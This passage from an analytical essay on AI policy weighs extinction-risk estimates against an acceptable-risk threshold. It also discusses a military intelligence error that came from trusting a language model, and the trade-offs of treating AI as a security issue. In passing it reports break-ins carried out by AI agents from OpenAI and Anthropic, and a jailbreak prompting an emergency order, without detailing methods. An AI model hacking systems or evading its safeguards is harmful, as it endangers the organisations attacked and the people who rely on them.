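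Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they treat existential warnings as part of the same problem. Some people who fear extinction want to race, but others want to stop. Starr's limit would also be demanding if anyone applied it to their estimates. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, this is

3% ÷ 78 = about 3.8 in 10,000 a year

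That is almost four times Starr's limit. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for this one technology comes to about half the limit. These estimates are too uncertain to serve as engineering data, as Khlaaf and Myers West would insist. But a society that kept the old thresholds could not ignore the warnings merely because they are speculative, and would have to ask developers for evidence that the true risk is lower.

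Biddle makes a different charge in the Intercept, that imaginary disasters distract people from real military ones. He cites a September 2026 CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to prepare an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. This happened because people trusted a false answer, not because a system had escaped human control.

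The case deserves more attention than it received, and it supports Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that the military test AI for each use. Biddle criticizes others for leaving the path to catastrophe vague, yet he says this incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding, a Chinese military response, escalation to nuclear war and then the death of everyone. Each step is possible, but he is extrapolating from a small incident to an imagined catastrophe, much as the people he criticizes do with the break-ins by AI agents.

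### What security framing can achieve

The strongest practical argument for calling AI a security threat is that governments then act. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science and language teaching on a scale that education alone had not justified. The same alarm also produced the mistaken belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, so exaggerated fear can lead to useful spending. But governments tend to spend the money on whichever danger people name. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would use public money to speed up a technology that others want to slow down.

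Security powers also bring secrecy, which has legitimate uses. Officials can tell a company about a foreign attempt to steal its models without revealing how they know. They can also require stronger protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such a rule would keep the weights from terrorists even if it were meant to keep them from China. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking officials' claims, which was the main difficulty in the Fable case. An independent body, such as a court or a legislative committee, could reduce this problem by reviewing the classified evidence without publishing it.

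The third advantage is speed. The US government went from Jassy's warning to an order in about a day, faster than any legislature could have acted. If the jailbreak had let attackers into hospitals or power stations, that speed would have mattered more than the order's legal defects. But the government took 18 days to lift the controls. A rule that made emergency orders expire after a week unless officials produced evidence would keep most of the speed and limit the harm from a mistake.

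Events in 2026 also bore out some early warnings. In 2019 the researcher Jade Leung predicted that national security concerns would lead states to impose export controls on AI developers. Warnings about autonomous hacking looked speculative when Johansmeyer wrote that AI was unlikely to make imagined cyber catastrophes a sound basis for policy. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents followed a year later. Nobody died, and the damage was far from a catastrophe, so his doubts about the largest claims still stand. Many of those who warned about hacking also warned about extinction. Being right about hacking makes them somewhat more credible on extinction, but that claim still needs its own evidence.
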